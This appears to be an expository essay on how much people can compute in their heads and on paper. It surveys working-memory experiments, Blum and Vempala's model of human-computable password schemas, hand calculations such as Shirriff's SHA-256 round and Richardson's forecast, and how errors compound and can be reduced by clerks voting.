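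The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that a person's focus of attention can hold about four items or chunks. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* (Golosio, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2015) explains that, in Cowan's account, a larger set of long-term memories around this focus is also active and ready for use. The older and more famous estimate was seven items, give or take two. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) argues that the two figures are compatible, because people who remember seven items are often grouping them. For example, someone who knows the date of the Norman conquest can remember 1066 as one item instead of four.

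A procedure uses up some of this space before it produces any results. Golosio and colleagues give the example of someone asked to add two to each of the digits 6, 3, 9 and 4. She has to remember the instruction as well as the four digits, pick out the current digit, recall the relevant sum, say the answer, and return to the list for the next digit. The four digits alone would fill Cowan's focus of attention, so she must be keeping some of this information elsewhere or refreshing it as she goes.

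Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, measured the limits of working memory in people working through computer programs in their heads. They ran four online experiments, each with 15 people who knew some Python. In the first, participants saw ten lines such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then had to give the value of every variable in a random order. They recalled 6.5 values on average when the variables were single letters and 7.2 when they were ordinary nouns, a difference that could be due to chance. Individuals varied widely, and five of the 15 averaged nine or more. The researchers told participants not to write anything down but could not watch them, so the highest scores may be inflated.

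The second experiment added calculation. Participants saw a program one line at a time, such as "x = 3 + 4" followed by "t = x − 1", and gave the value of each new variable before the line disappeared. Each program had 11 lines and ended at the first mistake. The 14 participants included in the analysis failed at line 7.9 on average, which corresponds to about six remembered variables. They did not remember significantly fewer variables than participants in the first experiment, but with such small groups the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

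Suppose x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, and the next line of the program is x − b. The answer is −6, and someone who answers 1 has probably subtracted t instead of b. Of the 101 mistakes, 53 fitted a mix-up of this kind, and they tended to come late in the program, around line seven. The other 48 looked like arithmetic slips and tended to come early, around line three or four. So people often still remembered the right values after losing track of which value belonged to which name.

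Crichton and colleagues also describe Graham Hitch's 1978 study of mental addition. Someone adding 138 and 326 from the right first gets 14, and has to remember the 4 while working out the tens and the hundreds. In Hitch's model, the chance of forgetting the 4 grows exponentially with the number of calculations done since. Unaided human computation differs in this respect from a Turing machine, whose tape preserves a symbol for as long as necessary.

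### Steps inside steps

Many procedures involve interrupting one task to do another and then returning to the first. In their third experiment, Crichton and colleagues showed participants the entire program, but blurred every line except the one under the mouse pointer. Participants could start at the top and remember each value, as a computer does, or start with the final line and look up what they needed. The second method requires less memory for values, but it leaves steps unfinished. If z = u − s and u is itself a sum, the participant has to work out the sum and then remember why she wanted it. Participants used this method in 55 per cent of trials, and in those trials they went back to each line 1.37 more times on average than when they worked from the top. Crichton and colleagues took these returns as signs of forgetting. In the fourth experiment, which split the program into functions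 that participants viewed one at a time, the two methods led to similar numbers of returns.

Language provides the best-known case of unfinished steps. Linguists call the structure of "the mouse the cat chased escaped" centre-embedding, because one clause sits in the middle of another. Most English speakers can follow that sentence, but they get lost with one more layer:

"The mouse the cat the dog bit chased escaped."

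The sentence is grammatical, and it describes the same events as "the dog bit the cat that chased the mouse that escaped", which is easy to understand. Three animals are fewer than the four items in Cowan's estimate, so the number of items can't fully explain the difficulty. The reader also has to remember which animal goes with which verb, and the animals are easy to mix up, like the variables in Crichton's second experiment. If she draws lines on paper from each animal to its verb, the difficulty mostly disappears.

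Nesting can also help people remember a sequence if its pattern is regular. Planton and colleagues tested this with sequences made from two sounds or two images, which can be written as *A*s and *B*s. They proposed that people store such a sequence as a short program in a mental language with few instructions: stay on the same item, change to the other one, and repeat a given number of times. Repetitions can contain other repetitions, so the program for AAABBBAAABBB is no more complicated than the one for AAABBB, even though the sequence is twice as long.

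In five experiments, participants heard or saw a sequence several times and then tried to detect occasional wrong items. They did worse when the shortest program for the sequence was longer. Program length predicted their performance better than six other measures of complexity, although which item usually followed which also had some effect. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues, 2023) found the same with sequences of 16 tones. AABBABABAABBABAB, for example, is easier to remember as "two pairs, then four alternations, all of it twice" than as 16 separate tones. In one experiment with 23 participants, program length accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across ten sequences in how well participants detected wrong tones.

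This private language is weaker than a Turing machine. It can describe any sequence of *A*s and *B*s, but it has no conditional instructions and each repetition runs a fixed number of times, so every program in it must finish. These limits let the researchers calculate the shortest program for any sequence. No algorithm could do this in every case for a language as powerful as a Turing machine, because it would have to work out which programs ever finish.

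The results concern how people store patterns, so they don't set a limit on what people can execute. Veselic's participants followed conditional instructions, which this language can't express. *Symbols and mental programs* (Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues) suggests that people have several such internal languages, for subjects such as mathematics, music and shapes, so even a perfect account of one would describe only part of what people can do.

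### Reading code in a scanner

Al Roumi and colleagues found that the brain regions involved in remembering tone sequences overlapped heavily with those used for calculation, and much less with those used for language. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) found something similar when people read computer programs, in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*. They asked 24 adults who knew Python to predict the output of short Python programs, and 19 adults who knew ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children, to do the same in that language. Participants were right 85 per cent of the time in Python and 79 per cent in ScratchJr.

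The code strongly activated regions on both sides of the brain that respond to many kinds of difficult task, including memory tests, logic and arithmetic. The language regions responded weakly or not at all. None of the general-purpose regions was specialised for code.

The researchers compared each program with a description of the same problem in ordinary sentences, to isolate the effect of reading code. Participants had to carry out the same operations in both versions, so the difference between them mainly reflects making sense of the code. The result therefore doesn't quite support the idea that people have a general-purpose processor for running programs. It does suggest that people deal with code using resources they also need for other difficult tasks, which may help explain why a distraction so easily ruins a mental calculation.

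### People who calculate in their heads

Some people can do mental calculations that seem impossible with a memory of four or even seven items. In several East Asian countries, children learn to picture an abacus and move its beads in their minds, and some of them can add, subtract, multiply and divide very large numbers quickly and accurately. Their abilities make it hard to defend any fixed estimate of what the unaided mind can do. At least three explanations are possible, each with different implications.

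Experts choose algorithms that need less memory. In a study that Crichton and colleagues describe, Jamie Campbell and Neil Charness had people memorise an eight-step method for squaring two-digit numbers. To square 47, a person finds that the nearest ten is 3 away, then adds and subtracts 3 to get 50 and 44. The person multiplies these in two parts, 50 × 40 = 2,000 and 50 × 4 = 200, adds the results to get 2,200, and adds the square of 3 to get 2,209. This replaces a hard multiplication with easy ones, but the person has to remember the 3 from the first step almost to the last. Participants made most of their errors by using one intermediate number in place of another.

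The choice of algorithm can make a large difference to how much a person must remember. Someone multiplying 4,738 by 6,295 in her head can avoid keeping a seven-digit running total by working column by column from the right. The last column is 8 × 5, or 40, so the last digit of the answer is 0 and she carries 4. The next column is 3 × 5 plus 8 × 9 plus the 4, or 91, so the next digit is 1 and she carries 9. No column comes to more than 145. If she says each digit aloud as she finds it, she needs to remember only the two numbers, her place in the calculation, the carry and a small sum. But if somebody writes down the digits for her, or she has to consult them later, she is in effect using external memory, as she would with paper.

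Another explanation is that experts remember more facts. Suppose a mental calculator knows the product of every pair of two-digit numbers. She can then split 4,738 into 47 and 38, and 6,295 into 62 and 95, and multiply the two numbers using four products instead of sixteen. She is executing a shorter algorithm with larger steps, which she completes by recall, and if she remembered enough facts she would hardly need to execute anything.

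The third explanation is that experts have more usable memory. Practice may allow them to store intermediate results in long-term memory, or in a mental image of an abacus, and retrieve them reliably a few seconds later. If so, Cowan's four-item limit would restrict what they can attend to at once but not how much they can use in a calculation. Their unaided memory would then be much more like a Turing machine's tape.

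These explanations make different predictions about unfamiliar tasks. If an expert relies on number facts or clever methods, they should be no better than anyone else at a new procedure that uses letters and arbitrary rules, but if they have a larger usable memory, they should do better at many such procedures. Researchers still disagree about whether training on a mental abacus improves anything other than arithmetic. Either way, claims about what people can compute in their heads need to specify the people and their training, since a month of practice may change what someone can compute more than an extra minute of thinking time does.

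### A weaker machine or a small memory

The limits found in these experiments could mean that the unaided mind is a weaker kind of machine than a Turing machine, such as the one Granger proposed, which keeps its memory in stacks. They could also mean that the mind works like a universal machine but has a small memory. A large enough finite-state machine could pass any fixed test, so experimenters have to vary the size and type of the problem to tell these two explanations apart.

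Some of the results fit the second description well. Crichton's participants could retrieve any of about six values in any order. With a single plain stack, they would have had to remove later values to reach an earlier one. Veselic's participants changed stored values and chose their next step according to the result. Reading from anywhere, rewriting and branching are most of what a universal machine needs apart from space. People fail on centre-embedded sentences with only three animals to remember, which suggests that they are bad at keeping track of interrupted tasks. This failure isn't evidence that they work like a weaker machine with a single stack, because such a machine handles centre-embedding easily.

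Both descriptions also leave out unreliability. If someone gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the result, she will complete a hundred steps correctly only 37 per cent of the time, however much memory she has. The experiments so far tend not to separate the effect of unreliable steps from that of limited memory. In Crichton's second experiment, each new line added both a step and a value to remember. In Veselic's, the face always had three features, and people made more mistakes about it when there were more swaps. The number of steps may explain this, but longer programs also gave participants more to remember, because they knew they might have to answer questions about earlier faces.

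An experiment could separate the effects of memory load and number of steps by using rule tables like Rule 110, which is one of 256 with eight entries. Participants would see the table but keep the row of 0s and 1s in their heads, treating its two ends as neighbours. The experimenter could lengthen the row to increase the memory load, or ask for more rounds on a short row to add steps without adding to what participants must remember between rounds. Hardly anyone would know the answers in advance, so participants would have to execute the steps.

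If people are like universal machines with little memory, they should be able to use a new table almost at once after practising with a few others. Their accuracy should fall gradually as the number of rounds grows, and sharply when the row becomes too long to remember. Any extra memory they gain should help with every table. For instance, if learning to remember each group of three cells as a single digit, with 101 as 5, lets them handle longer rows, it should do so even for tables they have never used. If they instead learn a separate routine for each table and row length, they would have to practise again after each change.

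It would be harder to tell a small tape from a small set of stacks. Someone with a plain stack should find it easier to repeat a list backwards than forwards, because the last item is on top, but most people find telephone numbers easier to repeat forwards. A nested-stack machine, however, can reproduce a list in either order. It fails at some tasks only when the inputs can be of any length, and people run out of memory on long inputs. On short inputs, an experimenter would have to measure how much people slow down and how many more mistakes they make as they jump between items that are further apart, and different assumptions about how the brain stores those items could explain the same results.

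## A formal model of what can be computed in the head

Experiments show how far people get with particular tasks. A general account of unaided computation also needs a definition of a step and limits on memory and time. *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model* (Blum and Vempala, 2020) proposes all three.

Their main example is passwords. Few people can memorise a different random password for each of dozens of websites, but a person can memorise one secret and a short algorithm that turns a website's name into a password. Blum and Vempala call an algorithm meant to be run in the head a schema, and the secret a key. They assume that everyone, including any thief, knows the schema, but only the user knows the key. A schema also has to be exact enough for a Turing machine to execute. Blum and Vempala (2015) point out in *Publishable Humanly Usable Secure Password Creation Schemas*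 that the common advice to take a sentence and join the first letters of its words fails this test, because it doesn't specify how to choose the sentence.

### Two memories and two costs

The model treats a person as a computer with two memories. Long-term memory has no fixed size. Writing to it is slow, and the person has to rehearse each stored item at intervals that keep doubling, but reading from it is fast once she knows where to look. Short-term memory is fast to read and write, but it holds only two or three pointers, each to one item such as a digit, a word or a picture. This is fewer than the six or so values people remembered in Crichton's experiments. Blum and Vempala found they could not use more while running a schema, and they suggest other mental functions may need the rest.

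The input is a string, such as the letters of a website's name. The user reads it from left to right and can jump back to the start, but cannot step back to the previous letter.

She can write to long-term memory before she runs the schema, but can only read from it during the run, so every intermediate result has to fit into short-term memory. This strong assumption rules out by definition the possibility that expert mental calculators keep intermediate results in long-term memory.

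The model measures the effort of preparation and processing separately. Preparation means learning the schema and creating and memorising the key. If the key assigns a random digit to each letter of the alphabet, the user rolls a ten-sided die 26 times and memorises 26 letters with their digits. Blum and Vempala score this at 78, one for each roll and one for each stored letter or digit. (Their general formula weights each roll by log₂ 10, which would make the total about 138.) Memorising a list takes less effort than memorising a map. The radio alphabet scores 26 as a list in order (Alfa, Bravo, Charlie) and 52 as a map, in which any letter has to bring up its word directly. The model allows ten minutes for learning a password schema and two hours for the key, including a lifetime of rehearsals.

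Processing effort is the number of reads from long-term memory plus the number of reads and writes in short-term memory. Moving a pointer counts as 1, and so does looking up a memorised digit. Arithmetic on two digits counts as the number of digits it produces. Adding 4 and 3 counts as 1, while adding 4 and 9 and keeping only the last digit counts as 2, because the user gets 13 and then 3. Generating a password may take at most a minute.

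### Skip-to-my-Lou, step by step

Blum and Vempala's Skip-to-my-Lou schema uses a key that assigns a random digit to each letter. The user starts a running total with the digit for the last letter of the name. She then goes through the name from the beginning, adding each letter's digit to the total and keeping only the last digit of the result. Whenever the total is below 5, she types it as part of the password. Otherwise she types nothing and continues with the same total.

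Suppose the key simply follows the alphabet, with A as 1, B as 2 and so on, keeping only the last digit. This would be a terrible secret, but it makes the example easy to check. The letters of GMAIL become 7, 3, 1, 9 and 2. Looking up the 2 for L, storing it as the total and moving to the G cost 3 altogether. The rest of the work costs 26:

| Letter and digit | New total | Look up | Add | Compare with 5 | Type | Move on | Cost |
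|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| M, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| A, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| I, 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| L, 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The password is 2324 and the total cost is 29. For a name of *n* letters, Blum and Vempala give an average cost of 5*n* + 3, or 28 for five letters, assuming that half the additions produce two digits and half the totals are below 5. At any moment the user needs only her place in the name, the running total and the digit she has just looked up.

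They expect each operation to take between a third of a second and one second. That allows 60 to 180 operations in a minute, enough for a name of 11 to 35 letters.

### Exact counts instead of growth rates

Computer scientists usually classify algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. In a polynomial-time algorithm, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as *n*² or *n*³. In an exponential-time algorithm, each extra symbol multiplies the number of steps by some factor. This difference outweighs everything else on long inputs, so theorists tend to treat polynomial algorithms as practical and exponential ones as impractical.

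People working in their heads can handle only short inputs. Blum and Vempala suggest that the limit may be 25 symbols, and compare an exponential algorithm that takes 10^(*n*/10) steps on *n* symbols with a linear one that takes 10(*n* + 10). For ten symbols, the exponential algorithm takes 10 steps and the linear one takes 200. For 25 symbols, they take 316 and 350. The exponential algorithm is slower only from 26 symbols, though by 50 it takes 100,000 steps against 600. Similarly, the quickest way to find out whether 91 is prime is to try dividing it by small numbers until 7 works. The number of steps in this method grows exponentially with the number of digits, but the known polynomial-time tests would take a person far longer.

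Constant factors matter too, although the usual analysis ignores them. Two of the schemas from 2015 take 3*n* and 7.5*n* + 1 steps, both linear in *n*. For a ten-letter name, that is 30 and 76 steps, and at one step per second only the first fits into a minute. Blum and Vempala therefore require a step count that is exact to within a small constant. Where they need to limit the computer attacking a schema, they usually allow it 10²⁴ steps, about eight weeks' work for the fastest supercomputer of 2018.

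### Two easy functions in a row

Programmers build complicated algorithms by feeding the output of one simple function into another. A universal machine also works repeatedly on its own output. Blum and Vempala warn that a person who can compute each of two functions in her head may still be unable to apply the second to the output of the first, because she has nowhere to keep the first result.

Suppose someone runs Skip-to-my-Lou on a twenty-letter phrase she knows by heart and gets about ten digits, at a cost of about 103. She then wants to run a version of the schema on those digits, which would cost about 53. She could manage either task alone. But the schema starts from the last symbol of its input, so she needs all ten digits before she can begin the second run, and she can hold only three items in mind.

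She could try to avoid storing the digits by rerunning the first calculation each time she needs one and stopping at that digit. This would take more than 600 steps. She would also have to remember two running totals, her place in the phrase, which digit she wanted and how many digits she had passed.

Some pairs of functions do work in sequence. If the second function needs the first function's digits one at a time and in order, she can use each digit as soon as she finds it and then forget it. Skip-to-my-Lou combines looking up digits with adding them in this way.

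Universality usually comes from combining a few basic operations without limit. But a person who can do each operation in their head can't necessarily do a long combination of them, so someone who can apply every rule of a universal machine may still be unable to run it. Any fixed limit on resources has this effect on any type of machine. For example, two methods that each take 40 seconds will exceed a one-minute limit when done one after the other.

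Blum and Vempala proved in 2015 that someone who hears a list of *n* random digits *k* times needs room in memory for at least *n*/*k* digits to say the list in reverse order. If she hears it only once, she has to have all the other digits in memory when she says the first, because that is the last one she heard. With room for two digits, she would need to hear a ten-digit list at least five times. The theorem doesn't apply if she can commit the list to long-term memory as she listens.

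### How many passwords give the key away

Blum and Vempala measure the security of a schema by a number, Q. An observer who has seen the passwords for fewer than Q names, drawn at random from some collection, has less than a one in ten chance of giving the next password, even with unlimited computing power.

The simplest schema replaces each letter with its digit, so that GMAIL becomes 73192. If the next name contains a letter that the observer hasn't seen, he has to guess its digit and will be right at most one time in ten. Q is therefore at least roughly the number of names he needs to see before a new name contains only familiar letters. Blum and Vempala estimated this number from 100,000 simulated trials:

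| Source of the names | Average | Minimum in 90 per cent of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 English words | 6.23 | 4 |
| 500 most popular website names | 6.60 | 4 |
| Random strings of seven letters | 7.54 | 6 |

So the lower bound is proved, but the figures come from simulation. By comparison, an observer would need fewer than four attempts on average against someone who assigns ten fixed passwords to websites at random.

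The 2020 paper applies the same bound to Skip-to-my-Lou, but the argument has a gap. Suppose the observer has worked out the digits for every letter of GMAIL except I, and so knows that the password begins with 23. For three of the ten digits that I could stand for, the last two totals are both 5 or more and the password is just 23, so a guess of 23 has a three in ten chance of being right. The schema may still resist attack well in practice. Rosenfeld (2016), in *Human-Usable Password Schemas*, an undergraduate thesis that Blum supervised, tested a close variant on random ten-letter names. His program needed 7.87 pairs on average, with ten guesses at each password, though a better program might need fewer.

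Q cannot be very large for any schema with a key of this size. Rosenfeld explains that each new pair should rule out about nine tenths of the keys that still fit. There are 10²⁶ ways of assigning digits to letters, so an observer with unlimited computing power needs at most about 26 pairs.

### Candidates without a proof

A schema could be more secure against an observer whose computer is limited. Blum and Vempala propose a one-way function that a person could compute in her head but a computer could not reverse within 10²⁴ steps. They fix a random string of letters that everyone knows and treat the key as the input. The user runs Skip-to-my-Lou on the string, and the attacker has to find a key that produces the same output. Trying all 10²⁶ keys would exceed the limit. Blum and Vempala know of no method that stays within it, but they haven't proved that none exists.

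The function is also probably impractical. The string should contain nearly every letter, which by their estimate takes about 85 random letters. Computing the function would then take about 428 units of work, or two and a half to seven minutes, well over the limit they set for passwords.

Their other proposal is a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short string of random digits, called the seed, into a string about twice as long that a computer cannot distinguish from random digits. Cryptographers can build such a generator from one that adds a single digit, by running it repeatedly on its own output. People can't do this in their heads because they can't remember the intermediate strings. In Blum and Vempala's version, the user instead runs Skip-to-my-Lou on the whole seed, then on every second digit, then on alternate pairs, and so on, keeping track on her fingers. They say they have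 "only a hope" that a computer cannot distinguish the output from random digits.

They prove that their main version fails with a ten-digit seed. An attacker can try every way of choosing which 20 of about 40 running totals appeared in the output. There are at most 2⁴⁰ choices, and each gives a set of equations that is easy to solve. The attack takes at most 10¹⁶ operations, or about 28 hours on a laptop by their estimate. A twenty-digit seed allows up to 2⁸⁰ choices, which makes the attack impractical.

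Rosenfeld's experiments give some support to the idea behind both proposals, that an attacker can't tell which letters produced digits. His program broke the ten-letter variant in at most about five minutes. With fifteen letters, it failed in many rounds even after running for several days. Lengthening the name from ten letters to twenty raises the user's time from about ten seconds to just over twenty, while the average number of possibilities the program must check for each password rises from 180 to more than 131,000. However, Rosenfeld acknowledges that a cleverer program might avoid this search.

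A schema that takes more work to use isn't always harder to break. For another schema, which adds a secret rearrangement of the ten digits, the user's work is 7.5*n* + 1, but Rosenfeld's program broke it in under a second.

In *Towards Human Computable Passwords* (2017), Blocki, Blum and colleagues proved that, for another family of schemas, forging a password is as hard as recovering the whole key. The security of these schemas depends on how hard it is to learn the key from examples. Rosenfeld adds that users need a computer they can partly trust. An earlier version of the paper (2014) uses a similar model of the user, with memory for three items and a short list of simple operations. One author could complete nine operations in 7.5 seconds after some practice.

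### Tests with people

In 2015, Blum and Vempala timed themselves on several schemas. On a ten-letter name, one of the two researchers took 10, 18 and 29 seconds with schemas whose costs were 30, 47 and 76, or between 0.33 and 0.38 seconds per unit of cost. These rates agree well, but on a three-letter name the highest-cost schema took 16 seconds, or 0.68 seconds per unit. They also timed eight other people on two schemas of equal cost and found similar speeds for both.

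In *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2018) taught password schemas to people they recruited online and followed them for a month. One group of 32 memorised a random consonant for each of twenty letters. Another group of 34 chose three words, such as "adjust flight computer", and replaced each letter with the next consonant after its first appearance in those words. Both groups added a fixed three-character ending.

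The typical participant spent 21 minutes learning the random letters or 11 minutes learning the method with three words, and then took 19 or 25 seconds to produce an eight-character password. Over the month, participants typed the correct password within three tries 98 per cent of the time with random letters and 91 per cent with three words, but they could press a button to see their key. Only 12 participants with random letters and 14 with three words reached the last session, in which 25 and 42 per cent of them never pressed the button. Samadi and colleagues counted only these people as successes and everyone who dropped out as a failure, which gave minimum success rates of 9 and 18 per cent.

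An eight-character password takes 17 units by their count, so participants took more than a second per unit, far longer than Blum and Vempala needed. The schemas also involved no arithmetic or running total. The study therefore tests whether people can memorise a key and look things up in it, but not whether they can run Skip-to-my-Lou or either of the unproved candidates.

*Trenchcoat* (2023) describes tests of newer password methods on 134 people aged 18 to 25, each of whom tried two. The methods rely on features of human memory that are hard to simulate on a computer, so standard cryptographic analysis can't establish how secure they are. Blum and Vempala require almost the opposite, that a Turing machine can execute every schema.

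### Mistakes, perception and intuition

The model doesn't account for errors, so its user never confuses the running total with the digit she has just looked up, as Crichton's participants might have done. The 2015 version assumed that an item fades from working memory if it isn't used for two or three operations, but the 2020 version doesn't. Adding up an algorithm's operations can therefore show that it is too long to finish in a minute, but not how often a person would finish a shorter one correctly.

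The model also leaves out perception. Its user reads one symbol at a time, whereas a chess player takes in a whole position at a glance. Blum and Vempala leave open how to model visual input, including the boards in speed chess and sudoku. They also exclude tasks such as counting the bicycles in a photograph, and their model has no operation for the intuition used in writing a story or discovering a law of nature. The model can't be used to show that such tasks are beyond the unaided mind, because it covers only people following explicit instructions on strings of symbols.

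*The Complexity of Human Computation* (Blum and Vempala, 2017), a preprint of the same work, suggests ways to extend the model. One lets the user keep her place in the input with a finger. Another gives her a pencil but no eraser and lets her read what she has already written. With the pencil, she could write down the ten digits from the twenty-letter phrase and run the schema on them.

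## What paper, time and other people add

Pencil and paper remove the tightest limit on computing in the head, because written digits don't fade while a person works on something else. She still needs time for every step and still makes mistakes, but several long calculations by hand show how far people can get despite these limits.

### The time a step takes

SHA-256 is a hash function that turns a block of data into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding an input that gives a desired output, which also makes it awkward to predict what a person calculating a hash will write. Bitcoin miners have computers run SHA-256 repeatedly until an output starts with enough zeros. Ken Shirriff describes trying this by hand in *Mining Bitcoin with pencil and paper* (2014).

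The function keeps eight words, A to H, of 32 bits each, and repeats the same round 64 times. In each round, a person has to:

1. compare A, B and C position by position, and write down whichever bit is in the majority;
2. go along E, copying the bit from F wherever E has a 1 and from G wherever E has a 0;
3. write out three shifted copies of A and note, for each position, whether the number of 1s is odd, then do the same for E;
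4. add these results to some of the words, a constant and a piece of the input, to get a new A and a new E, while the other words move along one place.

The first three tasks produce 128 bits. The last takes seven additions of eight digits each if she writes the numbers in base 16, which brings the total to 184 small operations, none harder than school arithmetic. Shirriff's first round took him 16 minutes and 45 seconds, or about five and a half seconds per operation, including the copying and converting.

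One attempt at mining takes 128 rounds, because Bitcoin applies the 64-round function twice. At Shirriff's speed this would take 1.49 days without a break, or four and a half working days. He did only the first and last rounds, using data that someone had already mined successfully. The input supplies words for only the first 16 of every 64 rounds, and his total leaves out the work of calculating the other 48 words from earlier ones. But he expected to get faster with practice.

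The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson finished a much longer calculation. He drove ambulances in France during the First World War, and between journeys he worked out how pressure and wind would change at two points over six hours, starting from the state of the atmosphere on the morning of 20 May 1910. He used a slide rule, a table of logarithms and 23 forms that listed the operations in order. He did every calculation twice and compared the results.

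Richardson wrote that drawing up the forms and doing the calculation took "the best part of six weeks". *Richardson's Forecast-factory* (Lynch, 1993) argues that this can only mean six weeks of 24-hour days. Richardson also estimated that 32 practised people, each perhaps ten times as fast as he had been, could do it in three hours. That comes to 960 hours of work at his speed (32 × 3 × 10), or about 42 hours per form. Lynch thinks Richardson probably worked about ten hours a week for two years. Lynch's reading is an inference from a rough estimate, but six ordinary working weeks would not fit Richardson's figures.

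The forecast failed, giving a change in surface pressure of 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of the atmosphere's normal pressure. But Richardson had executed his algorithm well. *Richardson's Marvellous Forecast* describes a computer model that follows his method closely and produces virtually identical results, including the 145 hectopascals. The error came from the observations he started from, and doing every sum twice could not have revealed that they were unsuitable as input. According to *The Development of Atmospheric General Circulation Models*, Lynch obtained a realistic figure by first adjusting the data so that pressure and wind were in balance.

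### A working life in steps

At one step per second, a person who calculates for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years completes 288 million steps. An ordinary processor core runs at about three billion cycles a second and can often complete at least one instruction per cycle, so it could match that number of steps in about a tenth of a second. Many of its instructions also do more than one of the person's steps, since a single instruction can add two numbers of nearly twenty digits.

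At Shirriff's pace of five and a half seconds per operation, the budget falls to about 53 million operations. A career would be long enough for about 2,240 Bitcoin hashes. A mining chip he describes computes two to three billion hashes per second, so it would compute that many in about a millionth of a second.

A person quickly runs out of time when the number of steps in an algorithm grows exponentially with the size of the input. Each added variable doubles the number of rows in a truth table, so at one row per second the truth-table test takes 36 working days for a formula with 20 variables, 37 working years for one with 28 and nearly two careers for one with 29.

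### Dividing the work

The number of steps people can complete grows in proportion to the number of people. At one step per second, 450 clerks could complete 3.24 billion steps in a year. Adding people helps less when the number of steps an algorithm needs grows exponentially with the size of its input. In 40 years, one person could complete a truth table with 28 variables, 450 people could complete one with 36, and everyone alive could complete one with about 61.

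People also have to be able to do the steps at the same time. The rows of a truth table don't depend on one another, so each clerk can take a different batch. But in SHA-256, each round starts from the words the previous round produced. Several clerks could share the work within a round, or calculate different hashes side by side, but nobody can start a hash's second round before someone has finished its first.

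Weather forecasting is easier to divide among people, because over a few hours the air at one place is affected mainly by conditions nearby. Richardson imagined a theatre full of people, each responsible for part of the map, and calculated that 64,000 of them could just keep pace with the weather of the whole globe. Lynch counted the squares on Richardson's map again and got 204,800 people. To be useful, a forecast would have to be calculated several times faster than the weather develops, which would take over a million people.

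In an extract from his book in ENS's *Lewis Fry Richardson*, Richardson explains that his estimate did not allow for the "very great gain in speed" when people specialise in simple parts of a complicated operation. The Mathematical Tables Project, which opened in New York in 1938 to give work to the unemployed, took specialisation to an extreme. It calculated tables of mathematical functions for scientists and engineers. Grier's *Mathematics for the Unemployed* describes how the project's mathematical director, Gertrude Blanch, turned methods from the scientific literature into worksheets for 450 people with little mathematical training.

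In Wakeman's interview *Survival Guide* (2005), Grier says that some of these people did not grasp negative numbers and most did not understand division. Blanch therefore set up separate groups for adding, subtracting, multiplying and long division. According to NIST's *Prehistory*, a history by the American standards institute that supported the project, the adders wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A notice on the wall listed their rules: black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and any mixture goes to Group 2. People could follow this small rule table correctly without knowing what a negative number was.

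The project's table of natural logarithms shows how much mathematics a worksheet could hide. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the project could get most of the table by adding entries from one published in 1778. Prime numbers have no smaller factors to use. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, gives the formula for primes above 10,009, in which ln stands for the natural logarithm:

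ln *n* ≈ ½[ln(*n* − 1) + ln(*n* + 1)] + 1/(2*n*² − 1)

The neighbours of the prime 10,037 are 10,036 (4 × 13 × 193) and 10,038 (2 × 3 × 7 × 239). The old table gave the logarithms of all these factors. Someone had to add these logarithms, halve the total and add a correction of about 0.000000005. The next correction is too small to affect the twenty decimal places that the project calculated.

The project produced 37 volumes between 1938 and 1946. These histories give no time per step, and Roegel notes that finishing quickly mattered less than keeping people busy. By 1940, according to The Christian Science Monitor, only half of the project's more than 300 human computers were working by hand, with paper and pencil.

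### How mistakes multiply

If a person makes a mistake with probability *p* at each step, and a single mistake ruins the result, she completes *n* steps correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one mistake per thousand steps, she has a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand steps and a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing ten thousand. (Language models that write out long calculations face the same problem.)

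An error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reviews research on human error in writing, programming and spreadsheets. People make two to five mistakes per thousand mechanical actions, such as typing a word, and 20 to 50 per thousand when they write a sentence, a line of code or a spreadsheet formula. Finding the right entry in a rule table and copying out the result is probably closer to typing than to writing a formula, but neither rate was measured on that task.

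People also underestimate how mistakes add up. Panko reports that many people who hear that 5 per cent of formulas are wrong expect a 15 or 20 per cent chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet. With ten formulas, the chance is already 40 per cent.

The 128 rounds of a Bitcoin hash take about 23,500 operations. To have an even chance of getting them all right, Shirriff would need to make no more than one mistake in 34,000 operations. A hash is an especially hard case because one wrong bit in an early round scrambles everything after it. In Richardson's calculation, an error in the third digit of a small quantity might hardly matter.

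The formula also assumes that nobody notices mistakes, but people often do. Panko describes a study in which students solving mathematical problems corrected many of their own errors. They found some because the result looked suspicious and others by rechecking their work as a routine precaution. Checking finished work is less effective. In experiments, people inspecting a spreadsheet alone found 50 to 60 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted. If a checker finds and corrects 60 per cent of a clerk's mistakes, the rate of undetected mistakes falls from 1 to 0.4 per thousand steps, and the chance of completing ten thousand steps correctly is still only 2 per cent.

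### Voting

Repeating each step works much better than looking it over. Suppose three clerks carry out every step separately and continue with the answer that at least two of them give. This answer can be wrong only if at least two clerks err. If each errs independently with probability *p*, that happens with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3*p*² for small *p*, because there are three pairs of clerks and both members of a pair err with probability *p*². At one mistake per thousand steps, this is about three in a million.

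| Mistakes per 1,000 steps | One clerk, 1,000 steps | One clerk, 10,000 steps | Three clerks voting, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | 97% |
| 2 | 14% | 1 in 500 million | 89% |
| 5 | 0.7% | practically none | 47% |

These figures are slightly pessimistic because they count every step that two clerks get wrong as a failure. If the two give different wrong answers, all three clerks disagree and can repeat the step.

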